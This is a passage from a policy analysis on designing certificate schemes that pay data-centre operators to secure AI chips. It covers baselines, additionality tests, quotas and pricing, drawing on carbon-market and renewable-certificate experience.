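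The same thing could easily happen with chips. Suppose two operators each run 100,000 chips, and 30% of each operator's chips were compliant in the reference year. By the time the scheme opens, one has reached 50% to satisfy its customers, and the other has slipped to 10% after moving into cheaper buildings. A 30% baseline still matches their combined average. But the first operator joins at once and collects $17.5 million a year for 20,000 chips that were already compliant. The second must convert 20,000 chips unpaid before it earns a certificate. If it can convert only 30,000, at $500 each, it would spend $15 million to earn $8.8 million, so it stays out, and the scheme causes no conversions.

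Compulsory entry would solve this if operators below their baselines had to buy certificates. A voluntary scheme can at least follow the sulphur rule and use the strictest of several measures, such as the higher of the operator's share in the reference year and its share on the day it applies. The first operator's baseline would then be 50%, and its windfall would disappear. The scheme should also make operators commit for a full crediting period, because the sulphur provision let owners add and withdraw units every year and so keep only those that had a surplus.

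Using operators that stayed out as a control group for those that joined can inflate the baseline. Emissions at the units outside the sulphur provision grew 21% from 1990 to 1995. Assuming the same growth for the joiners would put their emissions without the provision at 1.54 million tons. That is well above Montero's estimate and above the allowances they received, so the calculation would have shown no windfall. If a compute scheme uses a control group, it should choose the group before operators decide whether to join.

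### Factories that made more waste to destroy

In the sulphur case, companies mostly exploited changes that had already happened, but industrial-gas producers changed their own baselines. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) is an insulating gas, some of which escapes during production. Both trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of either earned thousands of carbon credits.

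The Russian projects belonged to Joint Implementation, an older UN market in which industrialised countries could sell each other emission cuts. The baseline was roughly the amount of gas a factory would have released if it hadn't destroyed any. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined four plants at two Russian sites that earned 54 million credits, about 6% of all credits issued in that market. Two of the three projects began with safeguards meant to stop operators from producing extra waste for credits. In June 2011 both projects dropped them, retroactively from January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10, far above the cost of burning the gas.

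Waste generation jumped from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from more product. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate of 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the SF6 waste rate at one plant reached 16.9%, against about 2% historically. Each tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For every 100 tonnes of product, the higher rate would raise the baseline from about 48,000 credits to 404,000, and the operator could earn nearly all of them by burning the waste.

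These projects would probably have passed an additionality test because, as Kollmuss and colleagues point out, a factory has no commercial reason to destroy either gas unless a regulation or another policy gives it one. The payment caused the destruction, but the operators also produced much of the gas in order to destroy it.

The projects' owners also changed their account of how much HFC-23 the plants had burned before the projects began. Their original documents stated that the plants had already been burning some of it, which should have lowered the number of credits, but the revised documents of 2011 stated that they had burned none. A different auditing firm confirmed each account.

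Similar behaviour appeared in the Clean Development Mechanism, the parallel UN market for projects in developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Unchecked* that one plant stopped making HCFC-22 when it could earn no more credits and resumed once it was eligible again.

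Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports research finding that some plants in these projects received too many credits because they had raised production in 2001–2004, the years used to set their baselines, while others received too few. The errors may have cancelled out across the whole market, which would limit their effect on total emissions, but the rule still favoured plants that had raised production in the baseline years.

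### How operators could manipulate a compute baseline

The simplest way for an operator to lower its baseline is to put off a planned security upgrade until the reference year is over. Suppose the baseline is a fixed number, calculated by averaging compliance over every hour of the reference year, and lasts for five years. Each hour that an operator delays securing one chip then lowers its baseline by one chip-hour in each of those five years. At $0.10 per chip-hour, the delay is worth $0.50 an hour for each chip, nearly a third of Sarı's median rent for an H100. If the baseline is instead a fixed share of the fleet, and the fleet has grown 2.5-fold, the same delay is worth $1.25 an hour. Few security upgrades earn an operator that much in extra rent, so many operators would wait, and the scheme would make data centres less secure before it had paid for anything.

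Some controls are even easier to manipulate because operators can switch them off. An operator could disable encrypted processing on its H100s for the reference year, then turn it back on and apply for certificates. This is closest to the Russian case, since the operator creates the problem it is paid to fix. Removing walls and guards would cost more and be harder to hide from customers.

A reference period that ends before the government announces the scheme removes most of these opportunities, but an old reference period repeats the problem in the sulphur programme, where the data were at least five years out of date. In an industry that grows 2.5-fold a year, even two-year-old data describe a fleet less than a sixth of the current size. Setting the baseline at the higher of the operator's share before the announcement and its share on application solves much of both problems. An operator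 that switches off its controls after the announcement gains nothing, because the earlier share still applies, and one that has improved since then gets a higher baseline. Operators could still delay new upgrades between the announcement and their application, so the gap should be short. The yearly check in the UN standard would catch some of the remaining delays if security was improving elsewhere in the industry.

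Unreliable records are another weakness, as the two versions of the Russian documents showed. An operator applying for certificates has an incentive to understate how secure it used to be. Evidence it gave to others before the scheme existed, such as answers to an insurer or security promises in customer contracts, is more reliable because the operator wanted to look secure at that time.

Operators can also earn more certificates by splitting a fleet between legal entities. The operator described earlier, with 250,000 chips, 60% of them compliant, and a benchmark of 50%, earns certificates for 25,000 chips as one company. Suppose it moves the 150,000 compliant chips into one subsidiary and the other 100,000 into a second. The first subsidiary has a baseline of 75,000 and earns certificates for 75,000 chips. The second is 50,000 below its baseline but owes nothing, because the formula treats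 a shortfall as zero. The group's income triples from $21.9 million to $65.7 million with no change to any chip. Under the fixed 30% share, the same split would raise income from $65.7 million to $92 million. Historical baselines create another opportunity, because a new company has no history and might start with a baseline of zero.

The designers of the sulphur programme foresaw a related problem, in which a utility would run its covered units less and its uncovered units more. Owners of underused units had to give up allowances in proportion to the shortfall unless other covered units in the same system made it up. A compute registry could similarly calculate one baseline for the whole corporate group and attach each chip's share to its serial number, so that the share passes to the buyer when the chip is sold. Joint ventures are harder, as are chips that a finance company owns but a cloud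 provider runs, because the registry would have to decide which group each chip belongs to before anyone applies.

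## Testing whether the payment changes the decision

A baseline is an estimate of how many chips an operator would have secured anyway. An additionality test is a yes-or-no judgment about whether the operator would have gone ahead with a particular upgrade without the certificate money. Carbon markets have tested projects this way since the 2000s, and the evidence suggests that many projects passed without needing the money. Compute certificates would have the same problem, because the applicant knows whether it needs the money and may have a reason to hide it.

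### Four tests

The current UN rules are in UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, the companion to the baseline standard for the Article 6.4 carbon market. Its second version took effect on 21 May 2026, but the draft's cover note lists only one change from the first, a footnote about locking in polluting technology. The tests that matter for compute are the same in both versions.

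| Test | What a carbon project has to show | Counterpart for a secure data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory surplus | No law already requires the cut | No law, licence or contract already requires the controls |
| Investment | Without credits, it would not be financially viable | Customers don't pay enough extra to cover the controls |
| Barriers | An obstacle blocks the project, and the credits overcome it | For example, a small operator can't get a loan |
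| Common practice | Few similar sites already do it | Few comparable operators already have the controls |

Every project faces the regulatory test and then, by default, investment analysis. A methodology can use barrier analysis instead if its writer justifies the change. Either way, the project must pass the common-practice test. A lock-in test is also compulsory, but a methodology may assume that equipment lasting ten years or less carries no lock-in risk. AI chips would qualify, so a compute scheme could leave that test out.

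### The retrofit calculation

Suppose a security retrofit costs c per chip-year, customers pay p more for secure capacity, and the certificate pays v. The operator earns p − c without the scheme and p + v − c with it. The payment decides the matter only if

p < c ≤ p + v

With a cost of $600 and a certificate payment of $876, the answer depends on the customers:

| Cost | Extra paid by customers | Profit without payment | Profit with payment | Result |
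|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $400 | −$200 | $676 | The payment decides |
| $600 | $700 | $100 | $976 | Windfall |
| $1,500 | $400 | −$1,100 | −$224 | No retrofit either way |

The first two rows differ little in practice. A premium of $400 a year is 4.6 cents an hour, or 2.9% of Sarı's median rent for an H100, and a premium of $700 is 5%. Two customers' rents could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to security, such as contract length, so an auditor would struggle to find the premium in the operator's accounts.

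The cost also depends on the return the operator requires. Suppose the $600 is the annual cost of a retrofit that takes $1,264 upfront and lasts three years. An operator that requires a 20% return needs to earn $600 a year from it, while one that requires 10% needs only $508. If customers pay $550 more a year, the retrofit returns 14.6% without certificates, so it passes the additionality test for the operator that requires 20% and fails for the one that requires 10%.

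The UN rules set the benchmark rate of return according to who could carry out the project. If several companies could, the benchmark is the more conservative of the applicant's own rate and the usual cost of capital in the sector. If only the applicant could, as with a change to an existing plant, the benchmark is the applicant's own rate. The result for a retrofit of an existing data centre would therefore depend on the applicant's own figure. A compute scheme would do better to apply one published rate to everybody, although this would wrongly refuse some heavily indebted operators that need a higher return.

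### Figures that only the applicant has

An operator whose customers pay $700 more per chip for a retrofit that costs $600 can pass the test by overstating the cost and understating the premium by 8% each. It reports a cost of $648 and a premium of $644, so the retrofit appears to lose $4 per chip. For 10,000 chips, the two adjustments are worth $8.76 million a year.

The UN standard requires a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the result holds under reasonable changes in the figures. Suppose the auditor lowers every reported cost by 10% and raises every reported premium by 10%. To qualify, the operator would then have to report a cost of about $720 and a premium of about $588, which is a riskier lie. But the same adjustment would also exclude an honest operator with a cost of $600 and a premium of $560. Its retrofit would appear to make a profit of $76, although it would actually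 lose $40 and the operator wouldn't do it without the payment.

Honest accountants can also disagree about the extra cost of a retrofit. Suppose $200 of the $600 pays for guards and cameras that the building's insurer would have required anyway. The extra cost is then $400, and a premium of $500 covers it. An operator that counts the guards and cameras as part of the retrofit can instead report a $100 loss, even if all its invoices are genuine.

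Another UN rule requires the applicant's figures to match those it gave its managers and lenders when the project began. The rule works well when there is a lender, because an operator that wants a loan has to show a profit. It is much less useful for Amazon or Google, which can pay for better security out of income. Such companies also run their own models on their own chips, in which case no customer pays a premium. The benefit is a lower risk of model theft. That reduction could be worth a lot, but it has no market price. The investment test would therefore be weakest for the companies that hold most of the world's AI compute.

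The test is easiest to apply when certificates are the project's only income. The UN rules then allow a "simple cost analysis", which only has to show that the project costs money and has no other income. Verified workload reports for outside inspectors might qualify, because few customers have any reason to pay for them.

### Barriers and common practice

The UN limits barrier analysis mainly to households and to small organisations that typically can't get outside finance. The applicant has to identify the obstacle with independent evidence, show that the credits overcome it, and show that it wouldn't prevent at least one alternative. Obstacles that can be expressed in money, such as high interest rates, go into the investment analysis.

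One obstacle on the UN's list that is common in compute is that one party pays for an improvement and another benefits from it, as when a data-centre operator pays for controls that protect its tenant's model. A large operator and a large AI developer can deal with this by raising the rent in their lease. A university cluster that hosts outside researchers for free can't, so the barrier test might be fair to it, but very little of the world's AI capacity is in that position.

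The common-practice test needs a measure of uptake, a geographical boundary and a threshold. The threshold can be very low. UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) records a dispute over a draft methodology for efficient cookstoves, which set the threshold at 4.5% of households already having an equally good stove. The supervisors sent the draft back to their experts, asking why they had chosen 4.5% and whether they had allowed for uptake that speeds up without credits.

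Faster uptake would be a serious problem in AI. If 4% of chips had a certain control and that share doubled every year, it would pass 4.5% in about two months. If the scheme had approved the control for three years, which the UN standard gives as an example of a suitable period, the scheme would still be accepting applicants when 32% of chips had it.

Concentration causes the opposite error. If one company with 20% of the world's chips secured its whole fleet, uptake would jump past any low threshold, and every smaller operator would become ineligible even though nothing had changed for them. Limiting each company's weight would help, as with benchmark baselines, and so would measuring uptake only among operators of similar size.

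### What the law already requires

The regulatory test looks simpler than the investment test because laws are public. The UN defines legal requirements broadly, including court orders, permit conditions and binding settlements with a government. A project fails if any of these requires it directly, or does so indirectly, for example by ruling out the alternatives.

A project can also fail the additionality test because of another subsidy. Suppose a government subsidises secure chips until one million are in service. If a certificate scheme pays for 50,000 of them, the government reaches its target sooner and pays for 50,000 fewer, but the total is still one million. The UN rules exclude such projects.

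They make an exception for laws that name the crediting scheme as a way to comply. A compute quota would need the same exception. Otherwise, a law requiring users to buy certificates could disqualify the chips that earned them.

Contracts need a clearer rule than the UN's. Nvidia plans to require neoclouds outside the US to use its monitoring service. This is a supplier's condition, not a law, and the phrase "any other legally binding mandates" in the UN definition may or may not cover it. For compute, the definition should name supply contracts, insurance policies and customer contracts.

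Some duties already overlap with what a certificate might reward, and others may start within a few years:

| Duty | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Model developers | August 2025, or August 2027 for models on the market before then |
| California's SB 53: a published safety plan that covers the security of unreleased model weights | The largest AI developers | January 2026 |
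| US export licences: whatever conditions the licence contains | Exporters and, through them, foreign buyers | Already in force; wider since 19 November 2026 |
| Proposed Chip Security Act: location checks on exported chips | Probably exporters | 180 days after enactment in the Senate's original version, so around mid-2027 if Congress passes it by the end of 2026 |
| Same bill: tamper prevention and workload verification | Nobody yet | A year-long study comes first, so hardly before 2028 |

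The European duty falls on the developer, while the certificate may go to the data centre. A data centre that hosts one of the most capable models has to be secure, because the developer couldn't lawfully use it otherwise. The same data centre may have no such duty when it runs a bank's software. Regulatory surplus would therefore depend on the tenant and could change whenever a lease ended. The law also requires only "adequate" protection, so the scheme's rules would have to define how much security counts as going beyond it.

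Under California's law, the developer writes its own plan and then has to follow it. Any security the plan promises becomes a legal duty and no longer counts as surplus, so a developer that hoped to earn certificates would have a reason to promise less.

The UN standard lets a project wait until its crediting period comes up for renewal before it repeats the regulatory analysis, so buyers can end up paying for measures that have become legal duties in the meantime. Suppose a data centre that hosts a model released in 2024 joins a compute scheme in January 2027 for three years. From August 2027 the law requires the developer to protect the model's infrastructure, but the certificates continue for another 29 months. At $73 per chip per month, buyers would pay $2,117 per chip over those months, or about $21 million for 10,000 chips.

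A compute scheme should check the law every year and stop issuing certificates for a security measure on the day the law starts to require it. Payments before that day may still be worthwhile, because they bring the measure forward by some months. However, an operator that expects a new law will count on fewer payments and may wait for the law. Companies that earn certificates would also have a reason to lobby against making the measure compulsory.

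### How well the tests worked in the Clean Development Mechanism

The largest trial of these tests was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN's older carbon market. Renewable energy projects there usually had to show that their rate of return was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them.

Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) assessed the market in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission's climate department. They examined the general rules, how applicants had applied them in real projects, and each major type of project. For 85% of the projects covered, and 73% of the credits these could supply from 2013 to 2020, they found a low likelihood that the emission reductions were both additional and not overestimated. They found a high likelihood for only 2% of projects and 7% of credits.

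The 85% figure combines two faults, so it could include projects that claimed too many credits but would not have gone ahead without the payment. It also rests on judgements about types of project rather than findings about what each developer would have done.

The differences between project types are more useful for compute. Cames and colleagues found that wind, hydropower, waste-heat recovery, fuel switching and efficient lighting projects were unlikely to be additional. Projects that captured methane from landfills and coal mines were likely to be additional, as were those that burned industrial gases, so long as no policy already required or promoted the burning. A wind farm can sell electricity whether or not it earns credits, but burning a waste gas brings in very little income apart from credits. By the same reasoning, certificates for security that customers already want will probably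 go mostly to operators that don't need the payment.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, tested individual projects without using the developers' figures. They located 1,350 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 472 had registered for credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one, built in the same state and year, that was smaller, had less wind and was farther from a grid connection. If a developer had built that worse farm without credits, the registered one almost certainly didn't need them.

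In one pair, a registered 91.8-megawatt farm opened at Jangi in Gujarat in 2011. A developer finished an unregistered 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari the same year. The smaller farm was three miles farther from the nearest substation, and its site would produce about 5% less power per megawatt.

For 265 of the 472 registered wind farms, Calel and colleagues found a worse farm nearby that was built without credits. Those 265 farms received 52% of the approved credits. That share is a minimum, because a farm with no worse neighbour may still have been profitable without credits. A lottery among applicants would have given these farms fewer credits than the UN's tests did. The 2025 journal version of the paper kept the 52% estimate.

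The method works only if a bigger, windier and better-connected farm is also more profitable. That could fail if, say, the owner of the worse farm had cheaper loans. To check, Calel and colleagues reduced the registered farms' output and raised their connection costs by up to 20%, and the result stayed broadly the same. Their estimate of up to 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions from the whole CDM is much less secure, because it assumes that the Indian figures apply to every country and type of project. Cames and colleagues' findings on industrial gas and methane suggest that the share of undeserving projects varied a lot.

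A compute registry could use the Indian method as a screen. The registry would record which operators already met the standard without payment before the scheme opened. It could then refuse an applicant if a smaller operator, in an older building and with fewer security-conscious customers, had already complied in the same country and year. The applicant couldn't change the result by adjusting its accounts. But the comparison group would soon be out of date, because few compliant operators would remain unpaid once certificates were available to everyone.

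### Testing each applicant or publishing a list

Instead of testing every applicant, a scheme can publish a list of the kinds of operator or upgrade that qualify. Both methods pay some operators that don't need the money and reject some that do, but in different proportions.

Suppose 100,000 chips could earn certificates for meeting a security standard. Clouds that serve banks have 50,000 of these chips, of which 5% would comply only if paid. General clouds have 30,000, of which 40% would comply only if paid, and small research clusters have 20,000, of which 90% would. Suppose also that a project test rejects 40% of the chips that would comply without payment and mistakenly rejects 10% of those that would comply only if paid.

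| Rule | Chips paid | Additional | Windfall | Deserving chips refused | Cost per additional chip-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 100,000 | 32,500 | 67,500 | 0 | $2,695 |
| Test each applicant | 69,750 | 29,250 | 40,500 | 3,250 | $2,089 |
| List: small clusters | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 14,500 | $973 |
| List: small clusters and general clouds | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | $1,460 |

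Here the longer list does better than the project test on both errors. This result assumes that an operator's type, which is public, predicts its behaviour fairly well. If 32.5% of chips in every group needed the payment, a list would be no better than choosing at random. With a list, the scheme would also pay to prepare and review fewer cases. An operator with 50 chips that spent $50,000 on consultants to pass a project test would spend more than a year's certificates are worth.

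The UN standard allows a kind of list, which it calls a performance-based approach, but only if a project that passes is at least 90% likely to be additional. The shorter list in the example just meets that threshold, and the longer one, at 60%, does not. The UN sets no similar limit on how many deserving projects a rule may refuse, and the shorter list refuses 14,500 of the 32,500 deserving chips.

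This strictness makes sense for carbon offsets. Calel and colleagues point out that a wasted offset lets its buyer pollute more, whereas a wasted subsidy only moves money. Compute certificates could resemble either one. If a public agency buys certificates and cancels them, a windfall costs taxpayers money but doesn't reduce anyone's security. If a company can buy certificates instead of securing its own data centres, 1,000 windfall certificates may leave unsecured 1,000 chips that the company would otherwise have had to protect. The UN's 90% rule would be a sensible starting point for a scheme that lets companies do this, while a scheme in which an agency cancels the certificates could reasonably use the longer list.

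Lists of project types presumed to be additional go out of date. Cames and colleagues thought efficient lighting projects under simplified rules were highly unlikely to be additional because many countries were already abandoning old-fashioned bulbs. A list for compute would probably need review every year, and operators might reorganise to fit a listed category.

The UN appears to be moving towards combining the two methods. The UNFCCC's draft third version of the standard extends the tests to grouped programmes, in which each project could either prove its own additionality or qualify by meeting criteria fixed in advance. An early UNFCCC draft on renewable electricity required every project to pass all the main tests. A later draft of *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system* also considered simple limits, such as accepting only projects in the poorest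 countries and small island states, or only hydropower plants up to 15 megawatts. When the supervisors adopted a methodology in July 2026, they also asked their experts to review its common-practice assessment and thresholds.

### The dispute over electricity accounting

Some people think certificates should carry no additionality test, a question now under debate for electricity. The GHG Protocol's proposed rules for reporting purchased power would let a company count a clean-power certificate only if the generator produced the power in the same hour the company used it and could deliver it to the company's grid. The generator could be any age.

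Six researchers and practitioners, three of them from the emissions-data organisation WattTime, filed a formal complaint, which appears with a reply from Bassen (2026), chair of the Protocol's Independent Standards Board. The complainants argue that the studies behind the proposal tested three conditions together (same hour, same region and new generators), but that the Protocol has adopted only the first two. They cite a model of US hydrogen production in which hourly matching had no effect on emissions once the modellers dropped the requirement for new generators. They also say that Google and Amazon have begun signing contracts with old hydro and nuclear plants, and that these contracts would count under the proposal even if they changed nothing.

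The Protocol bases its case on the purpose of a company's emissions report. It wants reported cuts to match real changes on the grid "in aggregate and over time", and it argues that hourly, local matching is more likely to achieve this than the present rules, which let a company match its use over a whole year. The Protocol accounts for the effects of purchases separately, and its working group on those effects has drafted a method that includes additionality tests. In reply, Bassen promises that the working group and the board will consider the complaint, but doesn't argue the point.

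An example shows why both sides have a case. In one hour, a region uses 1,000 megawatt-hours, 400 from an old hydro plant and 600 from gas plants that emit 240 tonnes in total. A company using 100 megawatt-hours would report 24 tonnes at the regional average. If it buys the hydro plant's certificates, it reports zero. The remaining 900 megawatt-hours still account for 240 tonnes, so everybody else's average rises from 0.24 to 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour. This divides the emissions accurately, provided that the other customers report the higher figure. But the company can announce a cut of 24 tonnes even though total emissions haven't changed. The complainants cite researchers' warnings that the emissions simply move to small firms and households, which face less pressure to report.

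The complainants are persuasive about the studies, since evidence for applying three conditions together doesn't support applying only two. They are less persuasive in arguing that a report of which power a company used must also prove what the company caused. They take no position on whether the Protocol should adopt all three conditions, and they accept that nobody can establish additionality with certainty. A contract with an old plant can also be additional if it keeps the plant from closing, as the US hydrogen rules recognise for some nuclear reactors.

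The division could be cleaner for compute than for electricity. As in the earlier hospital example, a certificate that comes with rented chips can be accurate and useful without being additional. But an AI company that buys certificates from a distant data centre that was secure long before the scheme began is in the same position as the buyer of old hydropower. It could fairly claim to have paid for certificates, but not to have made any chip more secure.

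## Setting the quota, price and payment period

Additionality is tested one operator at a time, but certificates usually sell at a single price. That price must be high enough to persuade the owner of the most expensive chip the scheme needs. Owners of cheaper chips then receive more than they needed, even if they did need some payment.

### One price for every chip

Suppose a law makes large users of compute buy 300,000 certificates a year, each covering one chip-year. Holders of chips that already comply can supply 200,000 at no extra cost. Another 60,000 chips would comply for $300 a year each, and a further 40,000 for $876. Meeting the quota takes all 300,000 chips, so the certificate price settles at $876.

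| Chips | Number | Cost per chip-year | Income at $876 | Income above cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already compliant | 200,000 | $0 | $175.2 million | $175.2 million |
| Cheap to secure | 60,000 | $300 | $52.56 million | $34.56 million |
| Expensive to secure | 40,000 | $876 | $35.04 million | $0 |
| Total | 300,000 | | $262.8 million | $209.76 million |

Buyers pay $262.8 million to cover $53.04 million of real cost. Most of the difference goes to owners of chips that already complied, and a vintage date or an investment test might exclude those chips. But the 60,000 chips that are cheap to secure would pass any accurate test, because nobody would secure them without payment, and their owners still receive $34.56 million more than they needed.

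The last 40,000 chips also cost buyers far more than they cost their owners. A quota of 260,000 chips would clear at $300 per chip and cost buyers $78 million. Raising the quota to 300,000 would lift the price to $876 and add $184.8 million to the bill, because buyers would pay the higher price for the first 260,000 chips too. That works out to $4,620 for each added chip, which costs its owner $876 to secure.

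Britain's Renewables Obligation worked similarly. Electricity suppliers had to hand in certificates for a rising share of their sales, or pay a "buy-out" price of 3 pence per kilowatt-hour they were short. Oxera's *Economic analysis of the design, cost and performance of the UK Renewables* (2005), written for the National Audit Office, estimated that all support for renewables up to 2027 would total about £21 billion, about £10 billion more than generators needed. Landfill-gas plants, which burn methane from rubbish tips, did best, receiving half the certificates in the first year and earning a return of over 20% when investors would have accepted about 6%. These are model results, and Oxera treated the £10 billion as the most consumers might lose, because electricity companies that owned generators might return some of it through lower bills.

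Sweden started a similar scheme in 2003. Bergek and Jacobsson (2010), in *Are tradable green certificates a cost-efficient policy driving technical change*, found that by 2008 it had increased renewable power at a low cost to society, but that consumers had paid much more than expected and producers had earned "very large rents" (income above what a supplier needs). Similarly, the compute example uses the cheapest chips available, but its buyers pay five times the real cost.

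Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has had renewable electricity certificates since 2002. In *Renewable electricity certificates in the Flanders region*, Van Humbeeck, Bollen and Al Marchohi (2012) estimate a loss of roughly 30% from using a single market price instead of paying each technology only what it needed. They call the figure rough because the regulator did not release all the data. Verbruggen, who studied the scheme's early years, also blames its excess profits on rules that ignored differences between technologies.

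### How large a quota

Whether a quota works depends on how many chips already comply and whether they may earn certificates.

| Quota | Who may supply | Price | Buyers pay | Chips newly secured | Cost per newly secured chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Everybody | Near $0 | Near $0 | 0 | n/a |
| 260,000 | Everybody | $300 | $78 million | 60,000 | $1,300 |
| 300,000 | Everybody | $876 | $262.8 million | 100,000 | $2,628 |
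| 100,000 | Newly secured chips only | $876 | $87.6 million | 100,000 | $876 |

The quota of 150,000 fails because the 200,000 chips that already comply can fill it. Buyers would meet their legal duty and the registry would report complete success without any more chips becoming secure. Excluding those chips and cutting the quota to 100,000 would secure as many additional chips as the 300,000 quota, at a third of the cost. The quota must also be cut because, if the regulator excluded the old chips but left it at 300,000, only 100,000 certificates would exist and their price would rise to the level of the penalty. With a penalty of $1,500, buyers would pay $150 million for certificates and $300 million in fines, and no more chips would become secure than under the 100,000 quota.

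The right quota also changes quickly. If compliant capacity grew 2.5-fold a year along with the industry, the 200,000 chips would become 500,000 in twelve months, and a quota of 300,000 would no longer require any extra compliance. A quota set as a share of all chip-hours adjusts for this growth, but a 50% quota would still have no effect if customers' demands raised the compliant share from 40% to 55%.

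In Flanders, generous support for solar panels produced far more certificates than the government had allowed for when it set the quota. According to Van Humbeeck and colleagues, the surplus pushed prices down, discouraged new investment and led some existing plants to shut. Oxera's *Reform of the Renewables Obligation* notes that in Britain, too, the certificate price might fall sharply once supply passed the quota, and that this risk may have been deterring developers from building. The British government responded with "headroom", which keeps the quota above expected supply.

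A quota higher than developers can meet doesn't help either. In the 2005 model, developers could not have built fast enough to meet the British quota before about 2009 at any certificate price. Setting the quota at what they could build would have cut support by about £0.6 billion, but they would have built slightly less and overpayments would have risen by £0.3 billion. A compute quota could also be impossible to meet if there were too few engineers to do the retrofits or auditors to check them.

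Regulators could publish a formula for the quota in advance, such as last year's measured share of compliant chips plus five percentage points. This would give investors some of the certainty that *Tradable white certificate schemes* recommends, based on its finding that a binding long-term target with a clear time frame matters in the Dutch and Swedish markets. Van Humbeeck and colleagues object that automatic adjustment makes the rules unstable and hurts new suppliers that own no renewable plants. A small cloud company with few compliant chips of its own would have the same objection.

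A rising quota also needs a spending limit, because the cost is easy to overlook. Belga News Agency's *Consumers foot the bill for Flanders' 13 billion euros green energy support* reports that only €1.8 billion of the region's renewable support from 2014 to 2023 came from the government budget. Electricity customers paid the rest. Britain capped the annual cost of the Renewables Obligation and two other schemes, at £7.6 billion for 2020–21, but the National Audit Office's *Controlling the consumer-funded costs of energy policies* criticised how the government used the cap. Utility Week reported that spending was heading for £8.7 billion even after the government had closed the Renewables Obligation early.

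### Separate quotas for old and new capacity

A scheme could set one quota for newly secured chips and a small one for chips that complied before it began. The small quota's only purpose would be to keep the owners of those earlier chips from dropping their controls because rivals are paid and they are not. If it paid at most $50 per chip-year, it would cost up to $10 million, on top of the $87.6 million for new chips.

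The second quota may not be worthwhile. In the example, excluding old chips altogether costs $876 for each newly secured chip, compared with $2,628 when they can join. Some owners of excluded chips might drop their controls, which would reduce the net gain in secured chips. But they would have to do so on about 67,000 of the 200,000 old chips before exclusion cost as much per additional secured chip. That seems unlikely where customers already insist on security.

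Oxera estimated that removing landfill gas from Britain's renewable certificate scheme, and cutting the quota to match, would have lowered support by about £2 billion and made almost no difference to the growth of renewables, partly because environmental law could require the landfill gas plants anyway. But overpayments across the whole scheme would have fallen by only £171 million in the central case. A higher price for the remaining certificates probably offset much of the saving, because fewer certificate holders would have shared suppliers' buy-out payments. Designers of a compute scheme should check how excluding old chips would affect the price of the remaining certificates.

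Other old plants in Britain had contracts from an earlier programme, the Non-Fossil Fuel Obligation. Removing these plants from the certificate scheme would have saved about £620 million, because consumers could have covered the contracts more cheaply through the levy that used to fund them. An existing government contract for secure computing would raise the same question of whether computing it already funds should also earn certificates.

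Splitting the market makes each part smaller, which makes it easier for large sellers to raise the price. In the example, meeting the new quota of 100,000 takes every eligible chip, so anyone holding 10,000 of them could withhold some and push the price up to the penalty. The quota should therefore be lower than the supply the regulator expects, even though this means securing fewer chips.

### More certificates for expensive upgrades

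Instead of splitting the quota, a regulator can issue different numbers of certificates for different upgrades, which energy schemes call "banding". Suppose the 60,000 chips that are cheap to upgrade are H100s whose owners only have to switch on encrypted processing and manage the keys, and the 40,000 expensive ones sit in buildings that need physical work. The regulator issues 0.342 of a certificate for each cheap chip and one for each expensive chip. The price stays at $876, so a cheap chip earns $300. A quota of about 60,500 certificates would secure all 100,000 chips for $53.04 million, exactly what the upgrades cost.

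The saving depends on the regulator knowing the costs. If switching on encryption actually costs $350, none of the 60,000 owners will do it. If the cost falls to $150, half of the $300 each owner receives is overpayment. The regulator also has to get its cost figures from companies that want those figures to be higher.

Britain introduced bands in 2009 and planned to review them every four years, according to the UK government's *Renewables Obligation consultation impact assessment*. At its recent growth rate, AI capacity would increase 39-fold in four years, so a compute scheme would need a review at least once a year. Flanders moved to a banded system in 2013 and now updates its figures for new plants at least annually. It still needs new limits, such as the maximum for wind projects starting from January 2026, set in the Flemish Government's *Besluit van de Vlaamse Regering tot wijziging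 van het Energiebesluit*.

Van Humbeeck and colleagues thought banding was the wrong reform for Flanders. They preferred to abolish the quota and guarantee each technology its own certificate price, mainly because one company, Electrabel, dominated the market. Electrabel could produce certificates cheaply by burning wood and other plant material in coal power stations it already owned, while its smaller competitors had to buy certificates or build more expensive plants. This objection applies strongly to compute, where five companies own most of the capacity and use a great deal of it. They could certify their own chips at cost, while smaller clouds would have to buy certificates, perhaps from those same five companies.

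### Price floors and ceilings

Flanders also guaranteed certificate prices alongside its quota. From 2006, grid operators had to buy solar certificates for at least €450 each, and a plant kept its guarantee for 20 years. The guaranteed price stayed at €450 for plants built up to 2009, while solar panels became much cheaper. Oxera's *Overcompensation assessment in relation to the pre-2013 Flemish green certificates scheme* (2022) compared the guaranteed prices with those that would have given the owners of a typical commercial plant an 8% annual return on their money.

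| Plant | Guaranteed price | Price needed | Owners' yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 2006 | €450 | €432 | 8.8% |
| Built in 2009 | €450 | €275 | 21.9% |
| Early 2011, 1,500 kW | €330 | €114 | 59.1% |
| Early 2012, 250 kW | €250 | €65 | 46.3% |
| Early 2012, 1,500 kW | €90 | €75 | 10.1% |

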